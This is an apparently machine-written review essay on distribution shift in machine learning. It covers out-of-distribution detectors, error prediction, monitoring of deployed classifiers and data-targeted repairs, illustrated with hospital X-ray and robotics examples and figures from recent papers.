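To illustrate the first premise, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

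They then tried to measure how much of the error is unavoidable. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle" classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have, and tested it on further images from the same sets. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. With a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect.

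Li, Lu and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong. Their oracle was limited to a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might separate more of the images. But most practical detectors do worse than the oracle because they have no information about which features matter. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. Finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

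The evidence on output-based scores is just as discouraging. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network's output can be uncertain about the label even when the photograph is familiar. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

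In a language test where the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold of this kind let through more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI. A detector that guessed at random would do equally well. However, SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the network may have judged many of those pairs correctly, in which case letting them through did no harm.

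#### Proposed remedies

In outlier exposure, developers show the network unfamiliar examples during training and teach it to be unsure about them. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes. Developers can also add an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

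Bayesian methods and ensembles of networks measure uncertainty about a network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but dogs will still be unfamiliar inputs for a network trained only on images of cats.

A model of how common each input is in the training data can also flag the wrong inputs, because a rare input isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Suppose each input is a single number drawn from one of the two bell curves in the threshold example. A perfect model of the familiar curve rates −2 and +2 as equally rare, though −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar curve. Flagging rare values gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging high values gives 0.92. But the evaluator needs some information about the unfamiliar inputs to know that high values are the ones to flag.

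The critique is strongest for new classes, where none of the network's possible outputs is correct. For milder changes, such as images from another hospital, Li, Lu and colleagues think it is often better to make the network handle the inputs than to flag them.

### Why detectors can still work

The experiments with dogs and porcupines show that a detector can fail badly, but not that it will fail on the inputs a particular hospital receives. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when a detector that learns only from familiar examples can work in principle. In general, detection is impossible, even if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It is possible if a known minimum distance separates the two groups. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest.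 It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also possible without a minimum distance if the groups don't overlap and the frequency of either group's inputs varies smoothly.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on many benchmarks because the data have properties like these. Their result is compatible with the failure on dogs. Dogs and cats look different in the original photographs, but a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gives them nearly the same features, which leaves too little distance between them for a detector to tell them apart.

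A detector can also take the task into account. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, built one for scientific models that predict quantities such as humidity or the flow of a fluid. They train a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input x and the scientific model's prediction y, it estimates how likely the pair is:

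ln p(x, y) = ln p(x) + ln p(y|x).

The first term is low for a rare input, and the second is low for a prediction that doesn't fit the input. The detector flags a pair if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for training examples. If the scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 7% of ordinary cases.

In a test on fluid flows, scores based on both the input and the model's prediction followed the model's errors closely. Scores based only on the input showed no clear relation to the errors, and the family of flows with the highest scores still had large errors. In another test, Raonić and colleagues trained a model to forecast humidity over South America 12 hours ahead. The detector flagged most cases from Australia and Oceania, where the model was moderately accurate, and all the cases from Africa and Asia, where it did poorly.

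The detector's AUROC for finding large errors averaged 0.945 over five tasks, ranging from 0.999 on one set of fluid flows to 0.808 on brain tumours in MRI scans. Other scores calculated from the same diffusion model averaged between 0.906 and 0.927, but the difference comes mostly from one mixed collection of flows. Without that collection, the detector averages 0.934 and the best alternative 0.931. Including the prediction therefore seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

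### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Raonić and colleagues graded their detector by whether it found large errors, but many researchers grade detectors by whether they find unfamiliar inputs. For the hospital, these goals can conflict:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector passes the image** | The system works as intended | A confident error, such as an X-ray with a misleading scanner mark |
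| **Detector flags the image** | An unnecessary review, such as a brighter image that the network reads correctly | A radiologist can correct the error |

A detector that flagged every image from a new scanner and no others would have a perfect AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. If the network were equally accurate on new and familiar images, the flags would only create work, and the detector would miss every error on the familiar ones.

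Scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs are often worse at finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for networks that recognise human actions from video and a record of movement between frames. On Kinetics-600, the AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.873 for plain confidence and 0.801 for energy. Confidence also did better on two of the other three datasets, and the two scores were almost equal on the third, a set of kitchen videos. One reason may be that an energy detector accepts inputs like the X-ray with raw outputs of 4 and 4, whose energy is low even though the network rates both answers equally likely.

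Liu and colleagues found another sign of error in such networks. The network's confidence from the combined video and movement data fell below its confidence from one of them alone more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the two sources pointed to different answers. The sources can also disagree on familiar videos, so this lower confidence is evidence of an error, not of unfamiliarity.

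### Assessing both together

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose one score for unfamiliar inputs and another for likely errors, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the input passes both checks. They count an accepted answer as a failure if the input is unfamiliar or the answer is wrong.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are familiar, and the network is right on 810 of them:

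| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 90 | 100 | 0.853 |
| Confidence only | 760 | 40 | 50 | 0.869 |
| Confidence and unfamiliarity | 740 | 38 | 10 | 0.877 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of familiar images that get an accepted right answer. In the last row, precision is 740/788 = 94% and recall is 740/900 = 82%. The second check removes 40 unfamiliar images but also 20 right answers.

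Evaluating separately how well a model detects unfamiliar data and how well its confidence predicts its mistakes can hide trade-offs between the two. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network normally and another on images with patches pasted in from other images. The second network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar digits, but its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. When the researchers assessed both abilities together, the normally trained network did better.

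For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, adding the best second score to confidence raised F1 from 0.570 to 0.592 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, such as digits, but only from 0.674 to 0.677 when they were similar to it. Li, Sha and colleagues also measured the share of accepted answers that were failures, averaged over all levels of strictness. For an ImageNet network, adding the second score lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% for very different images and from 24.1% to 22.6% for similar ones.

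These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test data. A second threshold can't make the best result worse, since the evaluator could always set it to accept everything. In practice, the evaluator must choose both thresholds before seeing the live inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then replacing the photographs with digits. The chosen pair gave an F1 of 0.260, while the best pair for the digits would have given 0.319. The chosen pair did slightly better than either score alone with a threshold chosen the same way (0.244 and 0.249), but using thresholds chosen on the photographs lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it.

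Their measure is better suited to new classes than to new scanners, because it counts the network's answer on an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner as a failure even when the answer is correct.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Forecast before deployment | Detection at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Source data, and usually a sample from deployment, with or without labels | A trained model, familiar examples to set the threshold, and each live input |
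| Timing | Before launch, and again when the model or the data change | As each input arrives |
| Output | Expected accuracy, a ranking of models, or a list of weak groups | A score for each input and a decision to pass or flag it |
| Blind spots | Shifts that break the method's assumptions, and kinds of input missing from the data | Confident errors, and unfamiliar inputs whose features look ordinary |
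| Cost of a mistake | The hospital launches a network that is not good enough, or rejects one that is | A wrong answer reaches a patient, or a radiologist reviews an image unnecessarily |

A detector's misses often share a cause. If it fails to flag one X-ray with a misleading mark, it will probably miss others with that mark too.

### Using a forecast to set the threshold and the staffing

Suppose the 1,000 images from the earlier example, 930 from wards and 70 from the emergency department, are one day's work at the second hospital. If the forecast accuracies are again 90% for ward images and 60% for emergency images, the network should make 93 errors a day on ward images and 28 on emergency images. Radiologists can review up to 240 of the day's images.

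With four errors in every ten emergency images, the hospital decides to have radiologists review all of them. For ward images, it will use confidence as the detector. The evaluator runs the network on an unlabelled sample to see how many ward images fall below each threshold. To estimate how many errors are among them, she uses the network's accuracy at each level of confidence on labelled source data:

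| Threshold for ward images | Reviews a day | Errors among the reviewed images | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ward images reviewed | 70 | 28 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 135 | 58 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 76 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 91 | 30 |

A threshold of 0.8 would require more reviews than the radiologists can do. A threshold of 0.7 leaves room for 40 more reviews on busy days. If a review takes three minutes, the hospital needs about ten hours of radiologists' time a day.

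This plan predicts the number of reviews more reliably than the number of errors left. The number of reviews depends only on the network's outputs, so it can be estimated from an unlabelled sample, provided later images resemble the sample. Estimating the number of errors left also requires assuming that accuracy at each level of confidence is the same as on the source data. Using source data to estimate the number of reviews as well would be a mistake. If only 80 of 930 ward images at Mount Sinai had a confidence below 0.7, the hospital would plan for 150 reviews a day and get 200.

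After launch, the share of flagged images can show whether the network is getting worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use it to monitor networks that continue to adapt to unlabelled data. Their method also works for a fixed network. It starts from an identity:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged.

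Without labels, the hospital knows only the first term on the right. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second with its value on labelled source data and drop the third. This gives a lower limit on the error rate, as long as the second term increases by no more than the value of the third.

Suppose that 6% of source images are flagged even though the model is right about them. If 14% of ward images are flagged, as forecast (130 of 930), the error rate on ward images is at least 8% (14% minus 6%), which is consistent with the forecast of 10%. If 30% were flagged, the error rate would be at least 24%. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the highest plausible error rate on source data plus a tolerance that the hospital chooses. Under the assumption about the second and third terms, Schirmer and colleagues can limit the probability that the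 monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs.

The alarm can be slow because it tracks the average error rate since launch. If the network's error rate is 10% for 90 days and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 23 days to pass 16%, even with perfect measurements. The monitor may also never detect confident errors, because it drops the term that includes them.

To find errors among the unflagged images, radiologists can re-read 20 of them, chosen at random, each day. The forecast implies 45 errors among 800 unflagged images, or 5.6%, so the radiologists should find about 34 errors in the 600 images they re-read over 30 days. If they find 60, the true error rate among unflagged images is probably between 8% and 12%, and the hospital should lower its estimate of the network's accuracy and look for what the new errors have in common.

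## Whether profiling before deployment makes models more robust

Suppose the second hospital learns before launch that the Mount Sinai network reads 90% of ward images correctly but only 60% of emergency ones. It could use the network on ward images only, which in the earlier example of 1,000 images would raise the accuracy of the network's answers from 87.9% to 90%. It could also choose another network that does better on emergency images, or ask the developers to train this one on more of them. People call all of these gains in robustness, but only the additional training improves the network itself.

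*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three uses for a profile of a robot's weaknesses: deciding where to use the robot's control program, choosing between programs, and deciding what new training data to collect. A profile doesn't change a model's parameters, so to improve the model, developers have to change its training and test it again.

Bansal and colleagues write that their experiments show CREDS to be valuable for "improving the robustness" of models, and that developers can use it to adjust a model before deployment, but they didn't test the claim about robustness. They trained and profiled their forests, but report no experiment in which they changed a model because of its profile and then retested it. They also don't use CREDS to choose a model, or a place to use one, and then check whether the choice was good.

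### Collecting data where the model fails

Jain and colleagues, whose method finds a direction from easy images to hard ones, did complete this loop. They used CIFAR-100, which has twenty broad classes with five kinds of object in each. They made one kind in each class rare in the training data, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. After training a network to recognise the broad classes, they added 100 images per class from a reserve and trained again:

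| How they chose the extra images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra images | 69.6% |
| At random | 71.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 71.6% |
| Furthest in the hard direction | 72.0% |

Random images account for 1.6 of the 2.4 points gained. The guided choice helped most on the rare kinds, which was its main purpose.

In a second experiment, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. They then retrained it, giving double weight to the training images that their method flagged as hard. For comparison, they also doubled the weight of every old woman and young man, using the recorded labels:

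| Training | Young men | Old women | Young women | Old men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 54.2% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Flagged images doubled | 59.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| True rare groups doubled | 60.0% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 79.7% |

The method did almost as well on the rare groups as a repair based on perfect knowledge of them, but both left accuracy on those groups about 30 points behind. A better profile could not have helped much because the repair was weak.

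Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, report a larger gain for a simulated robot navigating an office. A language model described the cause of each collision, and a second one grouped the descriptions into types, such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. The researchers then collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with these features. Training on these samples cut the share of failed runs from 46% to 18%, while training on the same number of samples collected uniformly cut it to 34%.

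This is the clearest evidence that knowing where a model fails can make new data more useful, but it comes from one experiment in one simulated environment. Gupta and colleagues report the improvement in "previously failure-prone regimes", so the retrained robot may not have improved as much elsewhere. They tested a run-time monitor on recordings from a different building, but they report no test of the retrained robot there.

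In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, a real robot arm picked up objects in about 65% of attempts under ordinary conditions but only about 10% when they changed the table height by a few centimetres. To predict such drops without running the robot, they used an image generator to edit ordinary camera images, for example by changing the lighting, and counted how many edited images had features unusually far from those of the training images. For one control program, the predicted success rates in twelve conditions were off by an average of 10 percentage points.

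The researchers next collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the robot was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue background and a different table height. After further training, success rates in these conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. A success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts at 14% or less, so these factors partly reflect how poorly the robot did before.

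The robot's success rate also rose by a factor of two to five under the other colours of light and background, for which Majumdar and colleagues had collected no data. This is encouraging, but red light is a similar change to blue light. They did not retest the robot with a person or unfamiliar objects nearby. They also did not compare the results with those from three hours of demonstrations in randomly chosen conditions, so any varied data might have helped as much.

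#### How much to add to each group

Developers who know which groups a model does poorly on often try to make all groups equally large in the training data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that equal sizes may be unnecessary. They analyse a simplified classifier with two normally distributed features, one that follows the correct label and one that follows an irrelevant attribute, such as the type of scanner. They calculate its accuracy on balanced test data after training on each of 117,649 mixes of the four groups. The balanced mix gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

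The reason is easy to see with an example. Suppose a hospital has these training images:

| Group | Now | All groups equal | Scanner unrelated to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| **Images to add** | | **900** | **300** |

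In both of the new mixes, knowing the scanner does not help to guess the diagnosis, so the best classifier in Pan and colleagues' model ignores the scanner and is 92.1% accurate either way. But their calculation depends only on the groups' shares, as if training data were unlimited. A real network might need more than 100 images of healthy patients from fixed scanners.

The hospital may also be unable to collect more images of the right kind. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) examines the common substitute of adding data from outside sources to help a group on which the model performs poorly. Such data follow a different distribution, so they can introduce a new shift.

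### Choosing the remedy from the cause

Collecting more data from a group the model handles poorly is the wrong remedy if the problem is that the labels have changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in accuracy into parts that call for different remedies. The method needs some labelled deployment data, but only enough to test a model, not to train one.

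The method first defines a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the source and deployment data, its shared frequency is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The method then changes one thing at a time. It moves from the source inputs to the shared inputs, then from source labels to deployment labels, and finally from the shared inputs to the deployment inputs.

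Take the car's pedestrian classifier again. The source photographs are 90% day and 10% night, and deployment is 40% day, 40% night and 20% fog. Suppose that accuracy by day stays at 95%, accuracy at night falls from 60% to 50%, and accuracy in fog is 30%. The shared distribution is then about 78% day and 22% night:

| Inputs | Accuracy for each kind of input | Average accuracy | Drop | Usual remedy |
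|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | As in source data | 91.5% | | |
| Shared | As in source data | 87.2% | 4.3 | Reweight the existing data |
| Shared | As in deployment | 84.9% | 2.2 | Add a missing feature, or label new data |
| Deployment | As in deployment | 64.0% | 20.9 | Collect the rare or missing kinds of input |

Most of the drop is in the last row, so the car's maker should collect photographs in fog and at night. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and last drops is partly arbitrary. In this example, the increase in night driving contributes to both.

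They tested the method on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. In each case they created the shift themselves, so they could check the diagnosis:

| Shift | Main cause found | Remedy | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the data | Changed relation between inputs and label | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Training only on people aged 25 or under | Inputs missing from training | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
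| Training with too many people aged 25 or under | Familiar but harder inputs | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

These gains are substantial, and two of the remedies needed no new people in the training data. But Cai and colleagues don't report testing remedies that didn't match the diagnoses. If new data from Maryland would also have raised accuracy to 70%, the diagnosis would have saved money without producing a better model than a remedy chosen without it.

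The distinction matters most for data in tables, such as census records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five such datasets with 86,000 model configurations in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They found that the main shift was a change in P(Y|X) in 80% of 169 pairs of source and deployment data. A profile made from source data alone cannot reveal such a change, and collecting more source data for weak groups would not correct it. Liu and colleagues don't expect any single model to do well across distributions that differ in this way.

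### The record of robust training methods

Researchers have also designed training methods meant to make models robust without profiling each one. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, trains a model to perform well on the worst-case distribution within a set distance of the training data. In a 2025 benchmark paper, Yu and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that no such method has performed significantly better than ordinary training on unfamiliar data. They therefore recommend putting more effort into predicting where existing models will work. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also cites evidence that robust training methods are ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

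Cai and colleagues used their diagnosis to find out why domain-adversarial training (DANN), a popular way of matching a network's features across source and deployment inputs, fails. They studied satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. The DANN network did no better in deployment than one with ordinary training. DANN reduced the drop in performance due to changed features, as intended, but made the drop due to a changed relation between features and labels much larger.

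Methods that target particular groups have a mixed record too. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided the same four datasets into groups in different ways and applied two standard methods to each division. It found that some divisions helped, while others lowered the worst group's accuracy and widened the gap between it and the best group. A profile that identifies the wrong groups can therefore make a model worse. A more recent method, MARLA, is meant to avoid this problem, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that it improves worst-group accuracy even when developers know only some of the groups, or none.

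Repairs based on a profile may still work despite this record. A general method has to prepare a model for unspecified shifts, while the reweighting that raised accuracy from 69% to 80% used the actual age distribution of the deployment population. New data can also supply information that no training method can extract from the old data. But given this record, a repair based on a profile should be judged by whether it outperforms ordinary training on the same number of new examples.

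### How a repair can go wrong

A repair can improve a model's performance under the shift that was profiled but harm it elsewhere. Jain and colleagues generated images from descriptions of hard cases, such as white cats on grass, and retrained the last layer of a network on them. Accuracy improved on real photographs that matched the descriptions, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Retraining on generic artificial images also lowered overall accuracy, to 78.4%, so less than half of the loss came from targeting the hard cases.

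If a stress suite shows that an X-ray network is weak on blurred images, developers can blur some of the training images. The network will probably do better on the same suite, but the gain may not carry over to natural shifts. To show that profiling helped, the developers would also need to compare this network with one trained on randomly chosen alterations.

Developers can also improve a profile without improving the model. Retraining a model to rely on a feature that has not shifted would raise its CREDS even if that feature predicted the label badly. Schwarzer and Niekum's training had a similar side effect in one run, making the model easier to forecast but more likely to fail.

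Accuracy figures can also mislead developers who use them to choose among repairs, even if each figure is measured fairly. Suppose developers try 20 repairs, all of which leave the model's true accuracy on emergency images at 80%, and test each repaired model on 100 images. If the 20 models' errors are unrelated, the best model will appear to be about 87% accurate. The developers would need to test it on new images to find out that it is no better than before.

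A model's average accuracy can rise even when its accuracy on one group falls. When Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the true rare groups, overall accuracy rose by 0.2 points, but accuracy on old men fell by 3.2 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding such groups when a model moves to new data. An expert decides in advance how large a group and how large a drop would matter, and the method looks for groups that exceed both limits. Developers could use the same method to compare a model's results before and after a repair.

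The important groups can also change. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* points out that they changed during the COVID-19 pandemic with new variants, vaccination and treatment. A fix for one year's weak groups might have missed the next year's.

### The experiment that would settle the question

The experiments on targeted repair each lack part of the comparison that would show whether profiling makes a model more robust:

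| Experiment | Compared with equally many unguided examples | Tested on shifts outside the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rare kinds of object in CIFAR-100 | Yes | No |
| Simulated office robot | Yes | No |
| Robot arm | No | Only other colours of light and background |
| Employment models | No | No |

A decisive experiment would combine both comparisons:

1. Choose the shifts before training, and set some aside that nobody may use for the profile. They should have different causes from the profiled ones. For X-rays, these could be whole hospitals that differ in scanners, patients and record-keeping.
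2. Profile one trained model, and use the profile to choose new training examples from a large pool.
3. Give a second copy the same number of examples chosen at random, and a third copy the examples with the lowest confidence. If the profile itself required labels, let the other copies train on equally many extra labelled examples.
4. Train all the copies in the same way, and repeat the whole process with different random seeds.
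5. Compare overall accuracy and the accuracy of each important group, on the profiled shifts and on those set aside.

If the guided copy outperforms the random copy only on the profiled shifts, the profile helped to repair known weaknesses. If it also does better on other shifts, profiling made the model more robust in general. If it does no better than the random copy, the gain came from the extra data.

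Each way of choosing data has to be tested on several copies of the model because chance differences between copies can be as large as the effect. D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies on pixelated photographs. With that much variation, a researcher would need about seven copies for each way of choosing data to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points, even with a very large test set.

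The number of held-out shifts matters too. If guided and random data were equally good, the guided copies would still outperform the others at all three new hospitals one time in eight, and at all five, if five were tested, about 3% of the time.

A first version of this experiment would take little compute for CREDS, because random forests with 64 features train quickly. Researchers could profile a CIFAR-10 forest on noisy images, add training images to the classes with the lowest credibility, and retrain it. They could then compare it with a forest given the same number of randomly chosen extra images, testing both on held-out STL-10 images from the nine classes the two datasets share.
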